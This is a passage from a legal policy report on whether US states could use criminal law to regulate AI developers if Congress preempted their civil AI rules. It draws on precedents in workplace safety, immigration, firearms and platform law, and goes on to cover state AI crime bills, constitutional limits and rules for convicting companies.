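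These cases are often slow. In October 2026, San Francisco's district attorney charged a construction firm and three of its supervisors with involuntary manslaughter over a trench collapse that had killed Javier Romero, a 25-year-old worker, three years earlier (KTVU, *San Francisco trench collapse*, 2026).

### Hiring unauthorized workers

The Immigration Reform and Control Act of 1986 made it illegal under federal law to hire people who have no right to work in the United States. It preempted state laws that impose "civil or criminal sanctions" on employers for such hiring, "other than through licensing and similar laws". States could therefore no longer fine or jail employers for it, but they could still act through licensing. For two decades, few states tested how far that exception went.

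Arizona tested the federal exception for state licensing laws in 2007. The Legal Arizona Workers Act required state courts to suspend the business licences of an employer that knowingly hired unauthorized workers, and to revoke them permanently for a second violation during a probation period. Its definition of a licence included a company's articles of incorporation. A corporation that lost those could no longer do business in the state, a harsher punishment than most of the fines that Congress had barred states from imposing. The law also required employers to check new hires in E-Verify, a federal database.

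The Chamber of Commerce sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to three in *Chamber of Commerce v. Whiting* (2011). Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the plain words, reasoning that articles of incorporation are a form of permission from the state, so a law that takes them away is a licensing law or at least a similar one. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, objecting that this reading made the exception so broad that it defeated the rule. He thought Congress meant licences connected to employment, such as those for firms that supply farm labour, and had carefully balanced penalties for illegal hiring against the risk that nervous employers would turn away anyone who looked foreign.

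*Whiting* is the best evidence on how a court might have treated a state that added a misdemeanour to its AI rules to qualify for the House exemption. Nobody doubted that Arizona had chosen licensing because it was the one tool Congress had left it, and the majority did not count that against the law. But Arizona had also deliberately copied the federal definition of an unauthorized worker and required its courts to rely on the federal government's finding about a worker's status. A state that added its own substantive AI duties would lack that protection against the argument that its law conflicts with a federal scheme.

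Several other states followed Arizona in using the kind of penalty that federal law had spared. Mississippi, South Carolina and Alabama, for example, all allow licence suspensions for illegal hiring.

Arizona's prosecutors, however, had brought only a handful of cases against employers by the time of the Supreme Court's decision. Three economists, Sarah Bohn, Magnus Lofstrom and Steven Raphael, nevertheless estimated that the law had reduced the state's population of Hispanic noncitizens by about 17%, or 92,000 people. They compared Arizona with a weighted mix of other states that had followed similar trends before 2008. This comparison can't separate the effect of the threat to employers from that of the state's other measures against unauthorized immigrants in those years, but it suggests that a sanction can change behaviour even when courts rarely impose it.

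Workers faced far more prosecutions than employers. Arizona had also widened its identity theft law to cover people who use false documents to get a job. Sheriff's deputies in Maricopa County raided dozens of workplaces and arrested hundreds of people, most of them employees.

The Supreme Court considered charges of that kind in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020). Police stopped Ramiro Garcia for speeding and later found that he had used another person's Social Security number. Kansas convicted him and two other workers of identity theft or of giving false information, based on the tax forms they had filled in when they were hired. The Kansas Supreme Court overturned the convictions because the workers had put the same numbers on the federal form that proves a right to work, and the 1986 Act forbids states from using that form, or the information in it, for most other purposes.

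The US Supreme Court restored the convictions by five votes to four. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the preemption clause protects only employers, and that information does not become off limits everywhere merely because someone also wrote it on a federal form. He added that state and federal criminal laws often overlap, and overlap alone does not create a conflict.

Eight years earlier, in *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Court had struck down a state law that made it a crime for unauthorized immigrants to seek work, because Congress had deliberately chosen not to impose criminal penalties on them for it. Together, the two decisions suggest that a state prosecutor can use an old, general crime such as identity theft against conduct close to the centre of a federal scheme, but that a new crime written for that conduct may be struck down.

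### Firearms

In the late 1990s, dozens of American cities sued gun makers over the cost of gun violence. Congress responded with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which bars civil suits against gun makers and dealers for harm that other people cause by misusing guns. Under the act's "predicate exception," a suit can go ahead if the company knowingly violated a state or federal statute "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns and the violation was a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of the harm.

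Under the AI drafts, a state law is more likely to survive if it is general, whereas a gun law is more likely to qualify for the exception if it is specific. In *City of New York v. Beretta* (2008), New York City relied on the state's crime of criminal nuisance. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit held that Congress did not mean the exception to cover a general nuisance law that did not mention guns and that courts had not applied to gun sales, even though the law was criminal.

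Connecticut's Supreme Court took a broader view in 2019. Families of people murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School argued that Remington's marketing of its rifle broke the state's unfair trade practices law, which covers all businesses. The court let the claim proceed, and Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022.

In 2021, New York's legislature passed a statute written to fit the exception, without waiting for other courts to agree. The statute requires gun companies to adopt reasonable controls against illegal sales and treats unlawful or unreasonable conduct that endangers the public as a nuisance. At least nine other states, including New Jersey, California and Illinois, have passed similar laws.

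The gun industry's trade association, the National Shooting Sports Foundation, challenged several of these state laws before anyone had enforced them. A federal judge blocked New Jersey's law in January 2023, but the Third Circuit lifted the injunction that August because the state had not yet threatened to sue anyone. In July 2025, the Second Circuit upheld New York's law against the claim that the 2005 Act preempts it in every application. Judge Dennis Jacobs agreed with the result but described New York's law as an attempt to get around the federal Act. The ruling left companies free to argue that the law is preempted when the state applies it to them in a particular case.

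Claims under these laws must also meet the exception's other requirements. New York's statute covers reckless conduct, but the federal exception requires a knowing violation, and the Supreme Court applied it strictly in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico had accused American manufacturers of breaking federal gun law by helping dealers who supplied drug cartels. The Court unanimously held that the complaint did not plausibly allege this, because it showed at most that the companies knew some dealers were breaking the law and did not stop them. The case did not involve the new state statutes, but a plaintiff using one of them will still have to prove a knowing violation.

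So far, the new laws have led to more disputes over their validity than findings that a company broke them. But state officials have begun to use them. New York's attorney general sued sellers of parts for untraceable "ghost guns", and New Jersey's sued Glock in December 2024 over pistols that criminals can easily convert to automatic fire.

### Online platforms

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. It does not affect the enforcement of federal criminal law, but it preempts inconsistent state law, and courts have applied that preemption to state criminal laws as well as to lawsuits. The House ban's exemption was nearly the reverse, since it spared state criminal laws.

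Of the four statutes, Section 230 is the clearest test of whether prosecutors step in when civil suits disappear. Civil claims against platforms over their users' posts mostly failed, so for two decades federal criminal law was one of the few ways to hold platforms accountable for those posts. Prosecutors used it occasionally. In 2011 Google forfeited $500 million over advertisements that Canadian pharmacies had aimed at American customers. It did so under a non-prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file no charges if the company keeps to set terms. Prosecutors also charged the people behind the drug market Silk Road and several escort sites. Most of the targets were sites whose main business was illegal, and the large social networks faced little risk of prosecution.

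Backpage, a classified advertising site that made most of its money from sex advertisements, shows how the exception worked. When Washington, Tennessee and New Jersey made it a crime to publish advertisements for sex with minors, federal judges blocked all three laws, partly because of Section 230. California's attorney general charged the site's chief executive and two founders with pimping in October 2016, but a state judge dismissed the charges that December because of Section 230. A US Senate subcommittee then reported that Backpage had edited advertisements to remove words suggesting that children were for sale, which made the site look much less like a passive host.

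In April 2018, federal agents seized Backpage and prosecutors charged seven people, mainly with promoting prostitution and laundering money. The company and its chief executive, Carl Ferrer, pleaded guilty. The founders' first trial, in 2021, ended in a mistrial, and one of them, James Larkin, died before the second. In November 2023 a jury convicted the other, Michael Lacey, on one count of concealing money abroad and could not agree on most of the other counts. A judge sentenced him to five years in prison and two former executives to ten years each.

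Days after the seizure, President Trump signed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA. It created a federal crime of running a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, with a maximum sentence of 10 years, or 25 in aggravated cases. It also widened the criminal exception by letting states prosecute conduct that would break this law or the federal ban on sex trafficking, and it let victims sue websites over trafficking.

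Three years later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that prosecutors had used the new offence once by March 2021, against the operator of a site called CityXGuide. The office found at least 11 federal criminal cases against people who ran platforms in the online sex trade, and prosecutors had brought nearly all of them under older laws. Justice Department officials said that the offence was still new and that prosecutors had already succeeded with racketeering and money laundering charges. Investigations had also become harder, as platforms moved abroad and took payment in more complicated ways.

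Platforms reacted to FOSTA before prosecutors used it. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements in March 2018, two days after the Senate passed the bill, saying it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Private suits under FOSTA outnumbered prosecutions, though the Ninth Circuit made them harder to win in *Doe v. Reddit* (2022), which required victims to show that the website itself had knowingly broken the trafficking law.

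### What the four records suggest about AI

States used an exception when they could write a statute to fit it, as they did with licences and gun marketing. After the OSH Act they mostly had no new statute to write, because the Act spared general law that already existed. The main AI drafts of 2026 also spare general law, so they are closer to the OSH Act. The House exemption was more like the licensing exception Arizona used, because any legislature could have satisfied it by making a violation a crime, and *Whiting* suggests that the courts would have allowed this. State legislators might not have rewritten their AI bills that way, though, because a criminal offence is harder to pass than a licensing rule and frightens more people.

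Enforcement against companies was limited in all four fields. Prosecutors preferred defendants whose guilt was easy to document, such as a cook with someone else's Social Security number or a website that existed to sell sex. If that preference carried over to AI, people who use a model to commit fraud would face charges far more often than the company that built it. A rarely enforced law can still change behavior, as when Arizona's workers and Craigslist responded to threats that courts seldom or never carried out. But this deterrence worked where the law named a particular act that a company could stop, such as hiring someone without papers or running personal ads. A general manslaughter statute gives an AI developer much less idea of what to stop.

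The workplace record probably overstates what prosecutors might do about AI in one way and understates it in another. Injured employees usually can't sue their employer because workers' compensation, a no-fault insurance scheme, replaces lawsuits. That left fewer alternatives to prosecution than there would be under an AI statute that preserved product liability and negligence suits, yet prosecutors still brought only a few cases a year. But OSHA makes tens of thousands of inspections a year, and the House ban would have left AI with no comparable inspectorate. Prosecution could therefore make up a larger share of enforcement against AI developers simply because there would be less enforcement of other kinds.

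The cause of harm may also be harder to establish with AI than in a workplace accident. An inspector who finds an unsupported trench and a dead worker can usually work out what happened. A model's contribution to a cyberattack may be one step among many, and the evidence of what its developer knew will be in the company's own test results. If a federal law also displaced the state rules that require developers to publish risk assessments and report incidents, prosecutors would start with less information than OSHA inspectors can give them about a factory.

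Licensing also gives a state less control over AI companies than over restaurants and building firms, because a developer can serve customers in a state where it has no office. States took 16 years to pass a statute written for the gun exception, whereas they began passing AI laws before Congress had settled on any text.

Until FOSTA, Section 230's criminal exception left the decision to prosecute a platform almost entirely to the Justice Department. Every AI draft that spares general criminal law would leave that decision to state and local prosecutors as well, who have more than 2,000 offices. A single district attorney could then file a case that federal officials would rather not pursue. California's attorney general charged Backpage's executives a year and a half before the federal government did, but Section 230 stopped her.

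## Would states turn their AI rules into crimes?

State prosecutors can charge only crimes that legislators have written into law, and none of the frontier AI statutes in California, New York and Illinois makes it a crime to break a safety duty. Adding a criminal penalty would not protect a state's rule from preemption under the main federal drafts of 2026, but it could under an exemption like the one in the House ban on state AI laws.

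### How a civil rule could become a crime

Suppose a state has copied the framework duty in California's SB 53, along with its civil penalty. Congress then enacts the House wording, and the state's attorney general can no longer enforce the duty. At its next session, the legislature passes a one-sentence bill making it a misdemeanour to knowingly violate the duty. The bill doesn't change what developers must publish, but because breaking the duty now carries a criminal penalty, the state can enforce it again, at least against companies that break it knowingly.

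Legislators routinely use a single sentence to make every violation of a law a crime. California's food and drug law, for example, makes any violation of it a misdemeanour. A state could pass a similar clause in one vote and make it a crime to violate any of its AI rules. Some legislators might support the clause without expecting a trial, just to keep the duty in law.

No state had time to try, because the Senate Commerce Committee dropped the exemption two weeks after the House vote. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, expected the House and Senate versions to have similar practical effects on existing state laws. That is plausible for laws that bound developers, because nearly all relied on civil penalties. The exemption would have mattered more for future state laws.

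### What would hold legislators back

If states turned their AI rules into crimes, they would have few prosecutors able to prove violations. Most local prosecutors' offices are small. In a 2007 census by the Bureau of Justice Statistics, about three quarters served fewer than 100,000 people. Few of them employ anyone who could determine whether a training run used more than 10^26 operations, or whether a published framework covers what the statute requires. A legislature could give the job to the attorney general, but in many states that office has only limited power to prosecute. The shortage would limit prosecutions more than it would stop legislatures from creating the crimes, since they can do that without funding enforcement.

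Prison sentences cost money up front in some states. Tennessee law, for example, requires legislators to budget for the extra prison costs of any bill that lengthens sentences. LegiList's *SB 1815*, a bill-tracking page, shows that in March 2026 legislators placed a bill on coercing people into suicide "behind the budget", so it had to wait for the spending plan. A misdemeanour punished only by a fine avoids this delay.

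A court might not regard a very light penalty as criminal. New York's penal code has petty offences, called violations, that do not count as crimes. California's infractions bring a fine but never jail. If a state punished a missing framework with an infraction, the developer would argue that this was not a "criminal penalty", and it might win. The possibility of a few days in jail would make the state's position much safer.

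Courts would probably have honoured a genuine misdemeanour even if a state had plainly added it to escape the ban. The Supreme Court's decision on Arizona's licensing law supports this view. Developers could cite *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), in which the Court held that a savings clause does not protect a state rule that conflicts with the purposes of federal law. But the House ban contained no federal safety standards for a state crime to conflict with. Its purpose was to pause state regulation, and Congress would have written the criminal exemption into the pause itself.

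The remaining question is political, because legislators who were willing to fine AI companies might not be willing to make them criminally liable. The bills of 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how far legislators will go.

### Crimes aimed at users

The Brennan Center's *Congress Shouldn't Stop States from Regulating AI* (June 2025) found that most of the main state AI laws passed since 2019 dealt with abuse by users, and that few placed meaningful restraints on developers. Brookings found that more than half of the states have legislated on deepfakes and other digital replicas, particularly intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

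Some of these laws extend existing crimes to cover the use of AI. Tennessee widened its child abuse imagery statutes in 2024 to include images that AI has generated or altered, with the same penalties, according to a tracker by the law firm Orrick. Other laws create a separate offence. In 2025, New Jersey made it a crime to produce deceptive audio or video for use in another crime, and Pennsylvania made it a crime to forge someone's digital likeness to defraud or injure them.

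The Michigan Legislature's proposed *House Bill No. 4667* (2025) goes further. Anyone who possesses, develops, deploys or modifies an AI system intending to use it for a crime would go to prison for eight years, on top of any sentence for that crime. The House Fiscal Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Felonies* (2025) describes the eight years as mandatory. The bill would also create a four-year felony for people who possess or develop a system intending to let someone else commit a crime with it. That could reach a developer that wanted the crime to happen, but not one that merely knew some of its customers were fraudsters.

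The bill's sponsor, Representative Sarah Lightner, introduced House Bill 4668 with it. The second bill would require AI developers to assess risks, hire outside auditors and publish safety protocols, and the attorney general could seek a civil fine of up to $1 million for violations, according to MIRS News' *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI*. Lightner defended the felonies by calling AI "a digital weapon that deserves its own penalty," but she left the developers' duties to civil law. Mackinac Center's *AI bills in Michigan House follow heavy-handed and punitive regulatory approach* objected to both bills, predicting that they would drive AI development out of the state. Some legislators also questioned whether the felony bill was clear enough, according to Fox 47 News' *Michigan lawmakers propose felony charges for AI-assisted crimes*. MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4667* lists no action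 on the felony bill after its referral to committee.

### Crimes aimed at companies that make or run AI tools

Since July 2025, it has been a felony in Tennessee to knowingly possess, distribute or produce software designed to make child sexual abuse material, with up to six years in prison for possession, according to LegiList's *SB 741*. When deciding what a tool was designed for, a court must consider how the defendant advertised it and what legitimate uses it has. The law would very likely not cover a general image generator, even if some of its users made illegal pictures with it.

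New Hampshire's law comes closer to reaching the large AI companies. Since January 2026, a paragraph in the New Hampshire General Court's *Endangering Welfare of Child or Incompetent* has made operators of chatbot services liable for the misdemeanour of endangering a child. It covers communications meant to get a child to engage imminently in sexual conduct, illegal drug or alcohol use, self-harm, suicide or violent crime. But the operator must know of that intent when directing the communication to the child. Nobody at a chatbot company reads each reply before a child sees it, so a prosecutor could hardly ever prove that knowledge. The law also exempts cloud providers and chatbots that are part of video games, television or films.

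Tennessee considered an easier standard for prosecutors. As introduced in January 2026, Senate Bill 1815 created a felony of coercive suicide that covered people who deliberately encourage someone else's suicide and also some owners of AI systems. An owner would be guilty if its system encouraged a person to attempt suicide after the person had told it of their intention, and if the owner should have known the system could do this and negligently left it accessible. According to LegiList's summary, the Senate removed the part on AI in March. Both chambers then passed the rest with no votes against and a penalty of up to 12 years in prison, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Rep. Ryan Williams passes bill to criminalize coercive suicide* (2026).

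### Tennessee's proposed felony for training AI

The broadest proposal also came from Tennessee. The Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 1455 / Senate Bill 1493* (2026), sponsored by Senator Becky Massey and Representative Mary Littleton, would have made it a Class A felony to "knowingly train artificial intelligence" to do any of eight things. Class A felonies in Tennessee, which include second-degree murder, carry sentences of 15 to 60 years.

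Two of the eight were encouraging or supporting suicide and encouraging or supporting criminal homicide. The others covered much more ordinary behaviour:

- giving emotional support, including through open-ended conversation
- developing an emotional relationship with someone, or acting as a companion
- acting as a licensed mental health or healthcare professional
- behaving so much like a person that a user would feel able to form a friendship with it
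- encouraging a user to withdraw from family and friends, or to hand over financial or other sensitive information
- simulating a human being "in appearance, voice, or other mannerisms"

As an article in the National Law Review objected, this would have criminalized mainstream features of virtually every major chatbot. The drafters tried to exclude customer service bots, video game characters and smart speakers, but the exclusions limited only the definition of "chatbot". The offence covered training any "artificial intelligence", which the bill defined separately and far more broadly. A company that trained a customer service bot to sound friendly and human could therefore still have committed the felony.

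The definition of "train" also included developing a large language model if the developer knew that someone would use the model to teach the AI. The firm that built the underlying model might therefore have faced charges along with the start-up that turned it into a companion app.

Injured users could have sued for their actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus punitive damages. A court could have ordered the company to shut down the system until it was retrained. The House exemption would have left these civil provisions in doubt but preserved the felony. The Great American AI Act draft would have displaced the felony provision, because that provision regulates how companies train models. The FRONTIER Act would probably not have displaced it, because the provision has nothing to do with disclosure, audits or incident reports on catastrophic risk.

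The felony never became law. On April 23, 2026, the Senate replaced the entire bill with a plan for a council to study AI and child safety. The same day, the House substituted a study by the Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (TACIR), and the Senate agreed, according to LegiList's *SB 1493*. TACIR's report is due by the end of January 2027. TACIR's *Research Plan* (2026) shows that the legislature treated the year's other chatbot bills with similar caution. Another bill on chatbots and children also became a study. A bill requiring developers to write safety plans and report incidents, the closest of them to California's SB 53, did not pass, and its caption did not list the criminal code among the laws it would amend. The only chatbot bill to become law as a regulation rather than a study bars AI from presenting itself as a qualified mental health professional. Senator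 Bo Watson objected even to that one because he worried that the words "develops or deploys" would reach developers and could stifle innovation, LexBlog reported.

### How many of these crimes reach developers

| Measure | Who could face charges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey deepfake law (2025) | People who make or share deceptive media | In force |
| Pennsylvania digital forgery law (2025) | People who forge a likeness | In force |
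| Michigan HB 4667 (2025) | Anyone who uses or builds AI in order to commit or enable a crime | In committee |
| Tennessee SB 741 (2025) | Anyone who holds, shares or makes tools designed for child abuse imagery | In force |
| New Hampshire HB 143 (2025) | Chatbot operators that intend to harm a child | In force |
| Tennessee SB 1815 (2026), part on AI | Negligent owners of AI that encourages suicide | Removed by the Senate |
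| Tennessee SB 1493 (2026) | Anyone who trains AI for the listed purposes | Replaced by a study |

Five of these seven measures could apply to a company that builds or runs AI, but only two are in force, and both require something close to a wish to cause harm. Tennessee's training felony is the only one that would have made ordinary development work a crime. None of the seven attaches a criminal penalty to a duty to publish, test or report. The Brennan Center notes that state legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, so others like Tennessee's may exist. But a frontier safety rule with a criminal penalty would have attracted a lot of attention.

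This record shows what legislators do when they can also impose civil penalties. Tennessee legislators chose between a felony and a study, and they could still pass a civil fine later. Under the House exemption, the choice would have been between a minor crime and no enforceable rule, and New Hampshire shows that a minor crime aimed at AI companies can pass. Industry would try to narrow such a law. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are already trying to get some key products exempted from state chatbot rules. The most likely result is misdemeanours in a few states, mainly those that already had the civil rule, covering knowing violations by the largest developers.

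A developer charged under such a law would challenge it under the Constitution, which limits criminal laws more strictly than civil ones in several ways. Suppose, for example, a state makes it a misdemeanour to "knowingly release a model without a published safety framework".

### Vagueness

The Due Process Clause forbids criminal laws so unclear that ordinary people cannot tell what they prohibit, or so loose that police and prosecutors can choose whom to punish. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said it tolerates more vagueness in civil laws because the consequences are less severe. Wording that is precise enough for a civil statute can therefore be unconstitutionally vague if a legislature adds jail time.

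The draft offence is too vague. A "model" could be a student's statistics homework. To "release" one could mean selling access to it, posting it for download or letting employees try it. A "safety framework" could be one page or two hundred. An engineer who adjusted someone else's free model and shared the result online would not know whether she had to publish anything.

A state could fix most of this by borrowing SB 53's thresholds and its list of what the document must cover. Adding the word "knowingly" would also help, because courts worry less about vagueness when the prosecution must prove that the defendant knew what it was doing. A jury would then mostly have to decide whether the document was on a website on a given day.

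It would be harder to criminalize a failure to follow the framework. The developer writes the framework, and if it promises "appropriate" safeguards before each release, jurors would have to decide what was appropriate. Criminal penalties could also weaken the frameworks, because developers would have a strong reason to make looser promises if breaking them could lead to a conviction.

Tennessee's felony would have had a much more serious problem. One of its offences depended on whether an individual "would feel" that a friendship with the chatbot was possible. In *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on groups of three or more people behaving on the sidewalk in a way "annoying" to passers-by, because conduct that annoys some people does not annoy others. People differ at least as much in how readily they befriend a chatbot as in what annoys them.

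### Freedom of speech

The First Amendment could protect a developer's code, its model's output or its right not to publish a document. The draft offence mainly concerns the right not to publish.

Federal appeals courts have accepted that computer code can be speech, but they let governments regulate what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted the program's function and not any ideas it expressed. A state could defend a condition on releasing powerful models in the same way. Although people can't read a model's weights, a researcher who posts them for anyone to download would have a stronger free speech claim than a company that sells access, because she is publishing something.

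The duty to publish a framework is more open to a First Amendment challenge. Governments can usually require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products, but not to voice opinions on contested subjects. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech. A developer could argue that its views on catastrophic risk are just as contested. The state would answer that a framework describes the company's own procedures, much as a chemical plant's emergency plan does. That answer is convincing for testing steps and reporting lines, but weaker if the state also requires the company to publish a judgment on how dangerous its technology is.

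Both arguments apply to civil rules too, but a criminal penalty strengthens the developer's case. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down federal limits on indecent material online, partly because the threat of prison could frighten people into silence.

Offences that depend on a model's output raise a separate dispute over whether that output is protected speech. In May 2025, in a civil suit over a teenager's suicide, the federal judge Anne Conway declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's replies were speech. If higher courts decide that they are, laws against encouraging suicide will be vulnerable. Minnesota's Supreme Court held in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014) that the state could punish a man for assisting suicides but not merely for advising or encouraging them. New Hampshire's drafters seem to have prepared for such a challenge. They limited their offence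 to communications encouraging a child to act "imminently", which resembles the US Supreme Court's long-standing test for incitement. The framework offence avoids the dispute because it applies whatever the model produces.

### Conduct in other states

Most of the leading American developers are based in California, so a crime created by Tennessee or New Hampshire would usually apply to people working in another state. A state can punish acts committed outside its borders if the defendant intended them to cause harm inside the state and they did, a rule the Supreme Court stated in *Strassheim v. Daily* (1911). The rule easily covers a man in Indiana who persuades a Tennessee woman over a video call to shoot herself. It does not fit well when a San Francisco company fails to post a required document on its website, because the omission may harm nobody in Tennessee. The state could strengthen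 its claim to jurisdiction by redefining the crime as making a model available to people in the state without a framework, so that part of the offence took place there.

The Commerce Clause also limits how far one state can control business in another. In 1997, a federal court in New York relied on it to block a state law that made it a crime to send indecent material to minors over the internet, reasoning that the law would govern websites everywhere. That reasoning is weaker since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court refused to strike down California's pork rules merely because they changed how farmers in other states raised pigs. The redrafted framework offence would probably survive a challenge, as it governs access by the state's own residents. Tennessee's felony would have been much easier to challenge. It punished training, which might take place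 entirely at a data centre in Oregon under engineers in California, and its text covered systems that nobody in Tennessee used.

A state that wins these arguments may still be unable to bring an executive to trial. The Constitution requires governors to return fugitives, but someone who was outside the state at the time of the offence does not count as a fugitive. Most states allow their governor to hand over such people but do not require it. In February 2025, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, refused to extradite a doctor charged in Louisiana over abortion pills prescribed from New York. A California governor could likewise refuse to send the head of an AI laboratory to Tennessee.

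The company would be easier to reach than its executives, because a court can summon a business that serves customers in the state. Collecting a fine could still be difficult if the company kept its assets elsewhere, since states do not have to enforce one another's criminal judgments.

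## How can a company be convicted of a crime?

To convict an AI developer, prosecutors must prove that the company itself committed the crime, but a company can act only through people. Legal systems that punish companies therefore have attribution rules, which determine whose acts and whose state of mind count as the company's. These rules differ so much that a developer could be convicted in Massachusetts and acquitted in New York on the same evidence.

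An invented case illustrates the differences. An engineer tests a new chatbot and finds that it sometimes tells people who want cleaning advice to mix two products that together give off chlorine gas. She records the result, marks it as serious and sends a report to the manager who approves releases. He never opens it. The company releases the chatbot, and three customers follow its advice and die.

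The engineer knew about the danger, but she had no say over the release and expected the manager to act on her report. The manager, who controlled the release, did not know about the danger. Neither consciously disregarded the risk, so neither was reckless. The manager might still be criminally negligent if ignoring a report marked as serious fell far enough below what a careful manager would do. The outcome therefore depends partly on whether the crime requires recklessness or only negligence.

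### Respondeat superior

US federal courts hold a company guilty of any crime that an employee commits within the scope of their job and at least partly to benefit the company. Lawyers call this rule respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". The U.S. Supreme Court established it in American criminal law in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). The railroad had published a price of 23 cents per 100 pounds for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit, but its traffic managers agreed to refund five cents so that customers would not send the sugar by water. A federal statute banned such rebates. A jury convicted the company and its assistant traffic manager, and the trial court fined the company $108,000 and the manager $6,000.

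The railroad argued that the fine punished shareholders who had done nothing wrong, and that no board of directors had the power to authorize a crime. The Court replied that employers already had to pay damages for wrongs their employees committed on the job, and it saw criminal fines as a small step further. Its main reason was that laws against rebates had failed while only individuals faced punishment, because the companies gained from the rebates. The Court accepted that companies cannot commit some crimes, but it did not list them.

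The employee's rank does not matter, and a company can be guilty even if it had forbidden the conduct. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld an antitrust conviction of Hilton Hotels because a purchasing agent in Portland, Oregon, had threatened to drop a supplier, against company policy and his manager's instructions. Smith (2022) observes that even scholars who favour corporate prosecution have worked hard to justify a rule this broad.

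The rule still requires one guilty employee. In the invented case, neither the engineer nor the manager committed a crime that requires recklessness, so the company did not commit one either. If the crime requires only criminal negligence and the manager's lapse was bad enough, he and the company are both guilty.

Massachusetts applies a similar rule to homicide. The prosecutor must show that an individual committed the offence, was working on a company project at the time and had the company's authority to act for it on that project. In *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp* (2006), a truck driver had killed someone while reversing. The jury acquitted his employer of manslaughter but convicted it of motor vehicle homicide, for which it was fined $2,500. An appeals court threw out the conviction for lack of evidence, but the Supreme Judicial Court, the state's highest court, restored it.

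### Adding up what employees know

Some prosecutors have tried to avoid having to prove that any one employee was guilty by combining what several employees knew. The leading case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). Federal law required banks to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of the withdrawals until a grand jury sent it a subpoena.

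The trial judge told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew on the job, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and a colleague knew another, the bank knew both. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted McDonough and the two head tellers accused of helping. The appeals court upheld the convictions, reasoning that big companies divide up information and should not escape liability just because no single employee had all of it.

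Lawyers disagree about what the case established. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, argue that the appeals court's finding of wilfulness depended on one head teller, who had deliberately left a withdrawal unreported because McDonough was "a good customer". But the jury had acquitted that teller of aiding the violations, so it may have convicted the bank on another ground. The judge had also allowed jurors to find wilfulness if the failure to report came from "flagrant organizational indifference", judged by how the bank trained its staff and checked their work. The appeals court approved that instruction because it read wilfulness in federal regulatory crimes as including indifference to the law.

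Prosecutors tested the theory again after a gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility, exploded in San Bruno in 2010 and killed eight people. A federal jury convicted the company in 2016 of pipeline safety offences and obstructing the investigation. The former federal prosecutor Steve Solow, in *What Does A Corporation Have to “Know” To Be Criminally Prosecuted*, called the prosecution the first in decades to rest on collective intent. Nyquist and colleagues disagree, citing the judge's final instructions, which allowed the jury to find that PG&E acted wilfully only if a particular employee had done so. Their reading is stronger on wilfulness, though the jurors could still combine employees' knowledge to decide what PG&E knew. When the Department of Justice announced the verdict, it blamed choices made by PG&E's leaders, but it had charged no executive.

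Other courts have rejected the theory. One civil fraud case accused Science Applications International Corporation, a government contractor, of hiding conflicts of interest. The D.C. Circuit (2010) set aside the verdict because the judge had told jurors to pool what different employees knew, which could have led them to find fraud where there had only been poor communication. The court added that the statute already covered a company that organized itself to avoid learning the truth.

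The real case closest to the invented one is *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America, Inc.* (2010), decided by the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts. Julia McCauley, a nursing home resident with dementia, had to wear a bracelet that locked the front doors when she came near. An administrative employee misunderstood an instruction to tidy up the records and deleted the order for the bracelet. Nurses who were supposed to check the records missed the deletion. A substitute nurse who did not know McCauley saw no order and did not look for a bracelet. McCauley left in her wheelchair, fell down eight steps and died.

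Prosecutors wanted to convict the company of involuntary manslaughter by adding these failures together. The court refused, because in Massachusetts the crime requires wanton or reckless conduct, and several people's carelessness does not add up to recklessness. It also thought that convicting the company when no individual had been reckless would raise due process concerns. It said *Bank of New England* was different because the crime in that case essentially required knowledge.

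Suppose a statute made it a crime to knowingly release a model that had failed a safety test, and one engineer at an AI company knew about the failed test while a manager knew about the release. A court that followed *Bank of New England* could convict the company because it would attribute both employees' knowledge to the company. A Massachusetts court could not convict the company of manslaughter on the same facts.

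Federal prosecutors are unlikely to develop the theory further for now. According to Nyquist and colleagues, Justice Department officials said in June and December 2025 that they did not want to hold companies liable for knowledge scattered among employees, and that a corporate case should usually include enough evidence to charge an individual. State prosecutors do not have to follow that policy.

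### How senior the guilty person must be

Every US jurisdiction allows criminal punishment of companies, but they differ on how high in the company the wrongdoing must reach, according to an article from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network. Many states follow the Model Penal Code, which sets two standards, quoted in *Corporate Criminal Liability*. Any employee's act can make a company guilty if the legislature plainly meant the offence to apply to companies. For other crimes, the board or a "high managerial agent" must have authorized, requested, commanded, performed or recklessly tolerated the offence.

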